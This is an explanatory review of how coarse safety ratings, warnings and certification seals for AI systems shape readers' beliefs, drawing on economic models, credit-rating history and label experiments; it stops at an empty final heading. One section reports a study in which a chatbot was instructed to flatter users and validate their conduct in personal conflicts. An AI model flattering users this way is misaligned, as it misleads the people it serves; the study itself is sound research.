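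A rater that wants readers to think a system is slightly safer than it is can still use a few broad categories accurately. In this model, safety runs from 0 to 1, and the rater wants readers to act on a value b above the true one. Readers act as if each system were in the middle of its category, and at the border between two categories the rater must be equally happy with either word. The border plus b therefore lies halfway between the two middles, which makes each category 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.05, the scale can have at most three categories, covering 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. A fourth won't fit because the upper three would take up at least 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. If a system's true safety is 0.40, for example, the rater wants readers to act on 0.45. The middle word leads them to act on 0.30 and the top word on 0.73, so the rater chooses the middle word,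 which is accurate.

The number of usable words falls as the rater's lean, b, grows. Once b reaches 0.25, only one category is left and the rating conveys nothing. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Sobel (2007), points out that an uninformative equilibrium always exists, even when a better one is available. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof of the main theorem, which still holds.

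Words have no fixed meaning in this model. Readers know how the rater uses each word, so "Level 5" would work as well as "Unacceptable". A rule that made a rater swap one word for the other would change nothing, while a rule that left it with fewer words could give readers less information. This favors the view that wording matters less than categories, but only because the model assumes that readers already know the rater's habits, which a parent who sees one label in a news story doesn't. Readers also disagree about which way an AI rater leans. One may suspect the Youth AI Safety Institute of leniency because it receives funding from OpenAI, while another may think that child-safety groups are alarmist. The first would assume that a label understates the risk, and the second would assume that the same label overstates it.

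The predicted shape is also wrong for at least one AI scale. A rater that favors developers should have its broadest category at the safe end, but AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", is very narrow.

The model does explain why readers learn so little from a developer's praise of its own product. Sobel notes that cheap talk fails when every sender wants the same response, which rules out cheap talk about quality. A developer that wants customers regardless of its chatbot's safety will always pick the most flattering words available. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate family of models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. If developers can prove how safe their systems are, the safest will do so, readers will think worse of the rest, and the next safest will then have a reason to follow. AI ratings fall between the two families. The Youth AI Safety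 Institute publishes its test results, but a reader without testers and psychiatrists can't easily check them.

### Coarse ratings that help someone

Finance researchers have developed the idea for credit ratings, which sort a continuous range of default risks into about two dozen grades. *Information reliability and welfare* (Goel and Thakor, 2015) models a rating agency that cares about both the companies it rates and the investors who read the ratings. The agency would like to inflate ratings a little, but prefers an honest rating to one that is inflated too much. With a fine scale, it could always raise a company's rating by one small step. On a coarse scale, the smallest possible inflation is a whole category, which is more than the agency wants, so it stays honest. The paper also finds that competition among agencies can make ratings coarser, so more AI raters would not necessarily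 mean more detailed ratings.

Goel and Thakor's explanation applies to AI only where a rater wants to please developers and can't prove its findings. A rater that publishes its test results next to the grade has another way to make the grade credible. It may still choose a short label because it is easier to read.

The effect of vague ratings on society matters as well as the reader's loss. *Can information imprecision be valuable?* (Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, 2024) describes a case in which vague ratings make society better off. It assumes three types of company: good, bad, and an intermediate type whose projects pay off only if its managers make a costly effort. With precise ratings, lenders would charge the intermediate companies too much interest for the effort to be worthwhile, so those companies get no funding. Sharing a grade with the good companies lets them borrow at lower interest,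 making the effort worthwhile.

This mechanism depends on the interest rate, and an AI safety grade doesn't set one. A mediocre developer that shares a "Good" with a much safer rival benefits from the rival's reputation but may have less reason to improve, since customers can't see the difference. The argument would apply to AI grades only if the extra customers made safety work more worthwhile to the developer, and neither the grade nor the model provides a reason to expect that.

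Biswas and colleagues distinguish coarse ratings, which are vague but right on average, from inflated ratings, which are too favorable on average. In their account, inflation is feasible only if some readers are naive. The "Moderate" label that covers both 8% and 20% is a coarse rating. It makes the higher risk look lower only when a reader takes it to mean 8%.

Short labels are also easier to use, and early bond ratings offer some evidence that this matters. John Moody published the first letter grades for railroad bonds in 1909. He took no money from the railroads, relied mostly on public data, and sold the grades to investors in a book when no regulation referred to ratings. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that yields rose by 14 to 26 hundredths of a percentage point, about 3% to 5% of the average yield, on bonds graded worse than their prices had implied.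 Rated bonds also became cheaper to trade, as the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed.

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that none of the standard theories of coarse ratings entirely fits this case, and suggest that the letters made complicated data easier to interpret. The partition model leaves out this benefit because it assumes readers use every detail they receive without effort. The result may not carry over to AI labels, though, because Moody's readers had money at stake and could compare the letters with market prices, and a school principal choosing a chatbot can't make that comparison. The 1909 grades also didn't replace a finer scale, so they are evidence for having a label but not for making it coarse. Moody's switch to finer grades in 1982 is more direct evidence on coarseness.

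### Why a rater might use soft words

The way a rater is paid can make its ratings too favorable, whereas coarseness alone does not. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that earns its fee only if the company it rates agrees to publish the rating. Companies won't pay to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns nothing by being honest about a bad investment. Lying earns the fee but risks the agency's reputation if the investment fails.

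In the model, half of all investments are good and never default. The agency's private test is right with probability e, a bad investment defaults with probability p, and being caught in a lie costs the agency R in future profits. When the test gives a bad result, the expected cost of publishing a good rating is e × p × R, and the agency inflates the rating if its fee exceeds this cost. If the test is right 80% of the time, a bad investment defaults 25% of the time and R is 100, the expected cost is 20. The agency would then report honestly at a fee of 15 but rate every investment good at a fee of 25.

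The fee depends on how many investors trust the ratings. Trusting investors take ratings at face value and will pay more for anything the agency calls good, so an inflated rating is worth more when there are more of them. Sophisticated investors know the agency's incentives and ignore its praise. Bolton and colleagues expect rating inflation to be worst in boom times, when more investors are trusting and failures are rarer.

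For AI ratings, the weak point is the assumption that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied. A default is public, but a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice may leave no public trace, and even a publicized harm doesn't prove that the rater hid anything. If people traced only one failure in ten back to the rating, the expected cost of lying in the example would drop from 20 to 2, and a fee of 15 would be enough to corrupt the agency. Because there is also no agreed incident probability, a rater that gave a "Good" to a system that later caused harm can say that harm was always possible, and nobody can show that its estimate was too low.

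Adding raters doesn't necessarily help, because companies can shop for the best rating. Suppose two honest raters each mistake a bad system for a good one 20% of the time, independently. A developer that consults both and publishes only the better result will have a good rating for 36% of bad systems. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend that companies pay before they see the result and that raters disclose every rating they produce. They also recommend oversight of the raters' methods, since a rater paid regardless of the result has less reason to be careful.

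Another paper, *Seller paid Ratings* (2022), emphasizes disclosing the seller's payments to the rater. In its model, precise ratings aren't feasible when those payments are secret, so buyers get coarse ratings that leave out some of what the rater knows. Inflation isn't the problem in this model because all buyers are rational.

Few AI raters are known to charge per published grade, so the conflict of interest is usually less direct. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, including OpenAI and Cohere, and also ranks their models. This gives it an incentive to design tests that suit its clients' strengths, and a rule about the wording of grades wouldn't catch any resulting bias in the choice of questions. The Youth AI Safety Institute harshly rated ChatGPT, a product of one of its funders. That is consistent with Bolton and colleagues'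 model if the funding doesn't depend on the grade, but it is only one case. Complete independence also has a drawback. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), assessors with no conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to judge a system's risks.

The closest thing to a test of these ideas on AI is a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), in which language models played developers, funders and a regulator over 40 rounds. In one variant, the evaluator became a business. Developers could pay to submit up to ten versions of a model and keep the best score, and paying customers got early information about new tests. If ten versions are equally good but their scores are noisy, the best score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations too high, even if the evaluator never lies.

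In both pairs of runs, paid evaluation widened the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction, by 0.011 and 0.008 on the simulation's scale. The developer that gained the most market share cut the portion of its budget spent on safety. Two pairs can suggest the direction of an effect but are too few to estimate its size. The effect on market concentration had the opposite sign in 30 simpler runs that used fixed rules instead of language models. Dave and colleagues also had to choose the developers' true capabilities and the users' needs, because nobody can observe either in the real market.

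## Experiments on warnings and seals for AI systems

Economic models rely on assumptions about how readers interpret a rating. Researchers can test these assumptions by showing people the same AI system under different labels, as media researchers have done with warnings on television programs. Most experiments on AI have used either a warning, meant to make people more careful, or a certification seal, meant to reassure them.

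Nearly all experiments on warnings and seals for AI systems measured trust, and few measured behavior. A label can change one without changing the other, so a drop in trust doesn't prove that a warning protected anyone.

### A warning about flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In earlier studies, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair it. Some legislators want chatbots to carry warnings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings help.

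The researchers recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analyzed the answers of 2,610. Each participant had lived through a conflict like one of four scenarios, such as excluding someone or meddling in someone else's business. Participants discussed their conflict for eight turns with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from November 2024, which had been instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed.

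One group saw no banner. The plain disclosure read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The flattery warning stated that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The harm warning repeated this and added that this behavior "has been shown to have negative impacts on people's social relationships" and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and how strongly they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two outcomes. An effect of 0.15 is small. With an effect of that size, a random person from one group would score higher than a random person from the other about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were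 no effect.

| Outcome | Plain disclosure | Flattery warning | Harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Intention to use it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
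| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both warnings made people think less of the chatbot, while the plain disclosure had no detectable effect on any measure. Only the harm warning significantly lowered people's opinion of the quality of the replies, but it reduced trust no more than the flattery warning did, so naming the harm added little. No banner significantly changed people's belief that they were right or their willingness to reconcile.

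Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change perceptions of a chatbot without reducing its influence, but their data only partly support the claim about influence. Before collecting data, they decided to count a warning as ineffective only if its whole confidence interval stayed below an improvement of 0.15. Three of the six intervals clearly extend past 0.15, so those comparisons are inconclusive. The flattery warning could have weakened people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.19 and raised their willingness to repair by as much as 0.17, and the harm warning could have weakened that belief by as much as 0.20. The strongest evidence of no effect is for the harm warning on willingness to repair, where the improvement was at most 0.09.

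All three banners slightly weakened people's belief that they were right, and the estimated effect was larger for harsher banners. These results may be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true effect of 0.09 would take about 1,900 people per banner, roughly three times as many as the experiment had.

The gap between perception and influence may also be narrower than it looks. The harm warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11, which is statistically significant, and people's belief that they were right by a similar 0.09, which is not. The contrast is much clearer for willingness to repair, which the harm warning barely changed.

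The experiment had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, so it can't show how much influence a warning could have removed. It also measured what people thought they should do, but didn't check whether they later apologized. People who saw either warning were less inclined to use the chatbot again. If they acted on that, the warning would protect them by keeping them away, an effect that a single conversation can't reveal.

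Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings that warnings don't change. People who saw the warnings felt just as understood and cared for as people who didn't, though they considered the chatbot less objective. People may also assume that a general warning applies to everyone but them. The researchers worry that warnings offer "a false sense of protection", though they didn't measure whether anyone felt protected. Their finding on the plain disclosure is the most useful for legislators, since recent bills have focused on that kind of message.

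### Seals that raised trust

A product either has a certification seal or doesn't, and usually a third party awards it after an audit. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, tested the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal with 35 criteria. They surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant chose a low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and a high-stakes one, such as medical diagnosis. Participants rated their trust in both from 0 to 100, read about the seal, and then rated the same systems again as if each had earned it.

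Trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose from 53 to 61 for the high-stakes uses and from 72 to 76 for the low-stakes ones. But the study had no comparison group, and between the two ratings the researchers asked participants how important the seal's criteria were and whether a seal would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Many people must have guessed what the study was about, which probably inflated the gains. Independent researchers ran the study, but the foundation that owns the seal paid a small part of the costs.

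The seal's wording didn't always convey what its owner meant. In interviews before the survey, 11 of 12 people found that the "security" criterion covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". Some interviewees noticed that the seal gave no information about accuracy and worried that it could lead to "blind trust".

In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues used a stronger design, showing a seal to only some participants. In the first two studies, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applications with a fictional AI system called MyJob. A simple seal marked the system as trustworthy AI, and a detailed seal also listed seven requirements from European Union guidelines. In the third study, half the participants judged systems for hiring and university admission, and the other half judged systems that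 recommend music and TV series. The table shows how many points higher ratings were with a seal, on a seven-point scale.

| Sample and seal | Trust in the system's competence | Trust in its goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 people, simple seal | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 232 people, simple seal | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| The same 232 people, detailed seal | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
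| 846 people, detailed seal | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The 232 people were divided among the two seals and a group with no seal. All the effects in the table are positive, but their sizes vary a lot. The simple seal's effect on intention to use was twice as large in one sample as in the other, although both samples had the same scenario and questions and were recruited through social media and direct messages. Most participants in these samples lived in Germany. The effect on intention was smallest among the 846 people recruited to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, so the best guess for the general public is an effect of well under one point.

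The third study also tested whether a seal on one product affects how people judge another. Some participants judged a system with a seal and then one described as uncertified. Others judged two systems without seals. People who had seen the seal trusted the uncertified system's competence 0.30 points less and were 0.29 points less inclined to use it. Raters test only a few of the products on the market, so a similar effect could reduce trust in untested products, even safe ones.

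### What readers assume when there is no label

Some labels have several levels, like the ratings in earlier sections. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some pictures had a traffic-light label, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low. Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose from red to green, and participants were willing to pay more for products with a better light. The light had no effect on opinions of the brand, perhaps because participants saw each brand with its light only once. The study also tested advertising slogans, which had no effect on any measure.

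Products without a light got about the same ratings as products with a yellow one. In economic models where sellers can withhold information but can't lie, readers are suspicious of a product with no label. Pfeuffer's participants instead assumed that such a product was average. If real customers do the same, a developer with a poor system is better off with no label than with a red one, and a voluntary scheme will attract mostly good products. Pfeuffer argues for mandatory labels on similar grounds.

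But the experiment gave participants little reason to be suspicious. The products and their makers were imaginary, and nobody said that a maker had refused a test. The third study by de Almeida and colleagues included an explicit lack of certification, which is closer to a refusal, and trust did fall in that case, but only by about a third of a point.

Both papers randomly assigned labels to products that didn't exist. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a label, but it means no evidence supported the seal or the green light. The rise in trust shows that people believe labels, but it can't show whether their trust was calibrated, since a seal on a dangerous product would have had the same effect.

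### Seals that made no difference

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals had no general effect on trust, but people who trusted the institution behind a seal trusted the AI system more. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* reports a similar result from an experiment on job interviews with 180 people. Whether certification made AI interviews seem fairer depended on how trustworthy people found the label.

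In the Swiss survey, 49% of respondents wanted the government to award seals, 37% wanted a nongovernmental organization to do it, and 5% a company. The practitioners Fischer and colleagues interviewed were more divided. One wanted a central body so that companies couldn't invent their own labels, while another thought access to the certification rules would be enough, because people could then check the system themselves.

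The experiment with the clearest measure of behavior concerned robo-advisors, which are programs that invest people's money. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an advisor. One group got an AI advisor with no information about its quality. A second got an AI advisor with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing agency best known for inspecting cars. A third got an AI advisor with a mathematical proof that it followed clients' risk preferences, and a fourth got a certified human.

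| Advisor | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly among the three AI advisors. The paper's title raises the possibility that a seal can change behavior without changing stated trust. The higher median investment with the verified advisor might suggest this, but the evidence is weak. The amounts varied widely, and each group had only about 130 people. The average investment was about €4,300 higher with the verified advisor than with the unlabeled one, with a margin of error of about €7,600, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a gain of nearly €12,000. The certified advisor's median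 was the same as the unlabeled one's. The money was also imaginary, so the investments show only what participants said they would do.

The wording of the seals may explain why this study found much smaller effects than de Almeida and colleagues did. The description of the certificate ended with a caveat: "However, this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly." The description of the proof had a similar caveat about the advisor's standards and processes. In their third study, de Almeida and colleagues told participants, without such a caveat, that a panel of experts had verified the system. It would matter to raters if the caveat canceled the seal's effect, but nobody has tested the same seal with and without the caveat.

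Tausch and colleagues also mention the possibility that seals help only products that people already distrust. The Swiss survey fits this, since trust rose more for the high-stakes uses, where it started lower. The British sample fits less well, because the seal had about the same effect on a hiring system as on a music recommender.

The seals in the robo-advisor study did have one significant effect, which was to make people feel that they understood the advisor better. They rated their understanding at 2.95 out of 5 without a seal, 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof. Few of them could have followed such a proof, so at least part of that understanding was probably an illusion.

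Experience can affect trust more than a seal does. When participants learned whether their imaginary investment had gained or lost money after five years, the result changed their trust far more than the advisor's seal had. In *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification made them more trusting and less vigilant at first, but these effects shrank once they had used the system.

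Experience may not correct a misleading label on a chatbot. A person who checks bacterial samples sees errors fairly often, but a parent may never see the one conversation in which a chatbot fails to mention a crisis line. Years of good experience could therefore leave a false impression of safety uncorrected.

### Different words for the same facts

Testing limits on wording requires experiments that hold the facts fixed and change only the wording, but few do this. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) came close, giving 102 people the same three levels of data security either as text or as a traffic light. The text labels produced more trust and less anxiety, but people would pay a larger premium for a higher level when they saw the traffic lights. Which format is more effective therefore depends on whether a rater measures trust or willingness to pay.

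The simple and detailed seals for MyJob described the same fictional system, and the list of requirements on the detailed seal raised trust in the system's competence by 0.55 points. Some increase is reasonable because the list told readers what the seal covered. But it contained no test results, so a developer could use such a list to gain trust without showing how well its system met any of the requirements.

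Results for the three chatbot banners suggest that a warning's content affects trust more than its severity. Trust fell when the banner described a specific behavior, but mentioning harm did not lower it further. This only weakly supports neutral wording, because the flattery warning wasn't neutral and told people that the chatbot might mislead them about themselves.

Labels on AI-made images involve a simpler choice between neutral and evaluative words. A platform could label the same retouched photograph "AI-generated", which describes how it was made, or "manipulated", which suggests that someone meant to deceive. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of such labels, concludes that their success depends largely on whether people trust how platforms apply them, and that mislabeling easily damages this trust. It also draws on earlier work in which the terms used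 for an automated system affected how fair and trustworthy people considered it. This is a reason for caution with "manipulated", because people who take the word to mean "fake" may decide that the labels are unreliable when they find it on an ordinary edited photograph.

Many chatbots display a permanent line telling users that the chatbot can make mistakes, which companies may value partly as a legal defense. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether such a line works any better than their plain disclosure. It may not, because the same line appears under right and wrong answers and so can't help a user tell them apart. If a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right and the disclaimer leads a user to reject one answer in ten at random, the user will reject, on average, nine right answers and one wrong one.

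Information about a particular answer can be more effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. But citations can also raise trust when the sources offer only weak support, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how people question chatbots' answers in real conversations.

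Nearly all of these studies showed each label for a few minutes to people who had never seen it. De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty of their seal limits how far the findings apply outside the experiment. A single session can't show whether a line that people see under every chat for years would have even less effect than a new banner or would gradually teach them to be careful.

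### Choosing between systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) let participants choose among ten AI systems, some of them poor, whereas those in the flattery experiment couldn't switch to another chatbot. Over ten rounds of tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could delegate the decision to one of the systems or decide for themselves. Some groups saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy score for each.

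People who saw the scores delegated about as often as people who saw nothing, but they avoided most of the poor systems. This helped them enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, although the benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the market. Another group also saw a score for data quality, which gave them all the relevant information. They avoided the poor systems too, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. This left them about 20% worse off than if they had delegated everything.

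In this experiment, information changed which system people used much more than whether they used one. If the same holds for safety, a relative grade like AILuminate's "Good" may move customers from one chatbot to another but have little effect on how many people use chatbots. That is uncertain, because the scores described accuracy and mistakes had only minor consequences for participants. Fear of serious harm might well keep people away from every system.

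The participants also saw a numerical score, and Erlei and colleagues didn't test whether a word such as "Good" or "Poor" would have steered people as well. A word would have hidden differences within each category, but it might have been easier to use in the crowded markets where people relied less on the scores.

These experiments provide little evidence about how schools, banks and hospitals choose AI systems, because the participants were individuals, mostly from online panels, with no employer to answer to. A hospital's purchasing team may read the test results behind a label, in which case the wording should matter less. But an official who approves a product labeled "High Risk" may later have to explain that decision to a board or a court, so the wording could matter more to that official than to survey participants. Researchers could test this by giving purchasing staff the same test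 report under different labels and asking them to approve or reject the product.

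## Experiments on risk words outside AI

Psychologists have tested risk words on television programs, food, medicines and climate forecasts for much longer than on AI systems. Some of their experiments change only the wording, which is rare in research on AI labels.

### Warnings and information labels

In 2006 the psychologist Brad Bushman published an experiment in which 900 people aged 9 to 77 judged one-paragraph descriptions of invented television films. Each description carried a warning label, an information label or no label. *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?* (Decock and Van Looy, 2011) reports that the warnings made violent programs more attractive than information labels or no labels did.

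An information label and a warning can differ by only a few words. In experiments that Bushman and Angela Stack published in 1996, the information label read "this film contains some violence" and the warning added "viewer discretion is advised", according to Wren's summary, *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*.

Bushman's explanation is reactance, the urge to do something because one has been warned or told not to. In this theory, people value their freedom to choose, so a threat to it is unpleasant, and doing the discouraged thing relieves the feeling. The theory also predicts that a warning from an important source will backfire more, because it puts more pressure on the reader. In the 1996 experiments, warnings did draw viewers most strongly when they came from the U.S. Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesperson on public health. This is a problem for AI raters, because the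 practitioners whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed thought a credible authority was one of the main things that made a label trustworthy.

Bushman (1998) repeated the comparison with food in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*. He asked 360 students how much they wanted to taste three kinds of cream cheese, then let them choose one to eat. The information label on the full-fat cheese read "In this product, 90% of the calories come from fat." The warning label added that the Surgeon General had linked fatty food to heart disease.

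Students who saw the information label wanted the full-fat cheese less than students who saw no label, by 0.27 standard deviations. The warning produced no significant drop, leaving desire about the same as with no label. The gap between the two labels (0.18) narrowly missed significance, so these results don't establish Bushman's conclusion that the warning made people want the cheese more. The safer reading is that the warning's extra sentence canceled the effect of stating the fat content.

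Students who saw either label chose lower-fat cheeses to eat than students who saw no label, by 0.24 standard deviations for the warning and 0.22 for the information label. By contrast, the chatbot banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered people's opinion of the chatbot without clearly reducing its influence. Bushman's students could easily choose another cheese from the same table and had little reason to think that fat harms only other people, whereas people talking to a flattering chatbot had no other chatbot to switch to and could easily think that flattery works only on others.

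### Does the backfire survive realistic labels?

Most of the early experiments gave only a short description of each film or game, and some made the label prominent. Bushman, for example, printed it in capitals between asterisks in his television experiments. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, suspected that this combination had produced the effect. They showed 657 Dutch pupils real DVD and game covers, with the official symbols at their normal size. Some covers had an age symbol, such as "16", and some had symbols for violence, sex and abusive language.

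The age symbols made no difference to the products' appeal. On a 10-point scale, average appeal was 6.00 without an age symbol, 6.02 when the pupil was old enough for the product and 6.01 when the pupil was too young. The 270 pupils who scored high on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking didn't react to the symbols either. The content symbols lowered appeal from 6.45 to 6.12 among 9- to 11-year-olds but had no effect on 13- to 15-year-olds.

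This result is fairly strong evidence against a general backfire, because the experiment had an 85% chance of detecting the smallest effect reported in an earlier review of the field. Another Dutch experiment had found that the same kinds of symbols made games more attractive to children who read only a short description. The difference is probably due to how the games were presented.

Realistic covers don't always remove the effect. Decock and Van Looy showed made-up but convincing game covers to 41 people, and the 20 minors among them chose covers with a label more often than covers without one. The 21 adults had no such preference, which fits reactance, since an "18+" symbol doesn't restrict an adult. But the violence symbol, which forbids nothing, attracted minors as much as the "18+" symbol did, so reactance can't be the whole explanation. The sample was small, and each person made 240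 choices among the same six covers under changing labels, which must have made the labels hard to ignore.

An AI rating can take either form. A small age symbol in an app store resembles the Dutch covers. A headline that calls a chatbot an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers is closer to Bushman's capitals, since many readers will see little else about the product.

It also matters who reads the label. Hamilton (1994), in *Marketing Violence*, analyzed the audiences of 2,295 films that American networks showed in prime time between 1987 and 1993, only 44 of which carried a notice advising viewer discretion. Fewer children aged 2 to 11 watched the films with notices, after adjustment for other influences on audience size. Hamilton concluded that parents had acted on the notices. Networks chose which films got a notice, so small children might have avoided some of those films anyway. Still, parents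 may heed advisory wording for their children even when the same wording tempts students who choose for themselves.

### Words for probabilities

Many risk labels use words to describe how likely a harm is, and readers attach very different numbers to the same word. The best-studied case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which defines its probability words in a table in its reports.

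Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the probability words, some could also open the official table defining them, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each word. The table below shows the median answers, combining the first two groups.

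| Term | Official meaning | Median answer, words alone | Median answer, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the printed range, the typical reader treated "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as the same. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Printing the ranges cut the share of estimates that conflicted with the official meanings from 53% to 41%. Letting readers open the table helped less.

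Budescu, Por and colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). In every country, readers again placed the IPCC's probability terms closer to 50% than the panel intended. The average reader took "very likely" to mean 62% and "very unlikely" to mean 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

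Some of this pull toward the middle occurs because probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. A reader can overestimate a 95% chance by at most 5 points but underestimate it by up to 95, so confusion of any kind lowers the average estimate. Whatever the cause, if a rater calls a harm "very likely", many readers will think the risk is lower than the rater found, which is risk laundering if they act on that belief. Calling a harm "very unlikely" will lead many readers to overestimate the risk.

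Frequency words on medicine leaflets lead patients to greatly overestimate the risk of side effects. The review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026) describes an experiment with 120 patients who took statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for patients who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Both words are neutral in tone, but they made the risk look four to nine times as large as the numbers did. Neutral wording can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate risk.

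### Printing the number beside the word

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of presenting American intelligence agencies' official meanings for probability words. They asked 924 people for the lowest and highest probability that the writers of each statement could have meant, then compared that range with the official one. For example, if a reader answers 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

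The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the range appeared in brackets beside the word. A link to a table and a pop-up note under the mouse pointer helped little. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the pop-up. In the 2014 climate study, participants opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

The 66% is weak evidence of understanding, because a reader could score 100% by copying the printed numbers. It does show that a definition on another page reaches few readers. That matters for AILuminate's "Good" label, because a company may quote it without its definition.

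A rater can also change the definitions to match what readers already think the words mean. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) describes how he and his colleagues used American answers to set new boundaries for the climate panel's terms, then checked them against answers from Britain and Australia. About 40% of the answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the official ones. Printing numbers produced a similar gain in the 2014 study, from 27% to 40%, but most answers still didn't fit with either remedy.

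Wintle and colleagues note that even weather forecasters who have learned official numbers for probability words convert them differently in different contexts. People usually take "likely" to mean 60% to 80%, according to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, but context can change their reading significantly. Statements about AI harm are also ambiguous because a harm can be very unlikely in any one conversation but almost certain to occur at least once among a million users. Readers of the Youth AI Safety Institute's grid have to guess what probability "unlikely" means and whether it applies to one conversation or to all users.

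Budescu and colleagues recommended printing a range beside every term and building the scale from one root word, such as "likely", with modifiers that show the order. A shared root would make the order clearer, but volunteers had trouble even with "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Without printed ranges, 64% of volunteers put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order, compared with 50% with them.

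Under the American standard for product safety signs, "danger" marks a hazard that will kill or seriously injure anyone who doesn't avoid it, "warning" marks one that could do so, and "caution" marks one that could cause minor or moderate injury. Studies of these signs have generally found that people rank "danger" highest but have trouble distinguishing "warning" from "caution". The everyday meanings of those two words don't show which is worse. If an AI rater used all three words, readers would probably see only two levels of risk. "Good" and "Fair" may be similarly hard to rank for anyone who hasn't seen the whole scale.

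### Milder words for the same act

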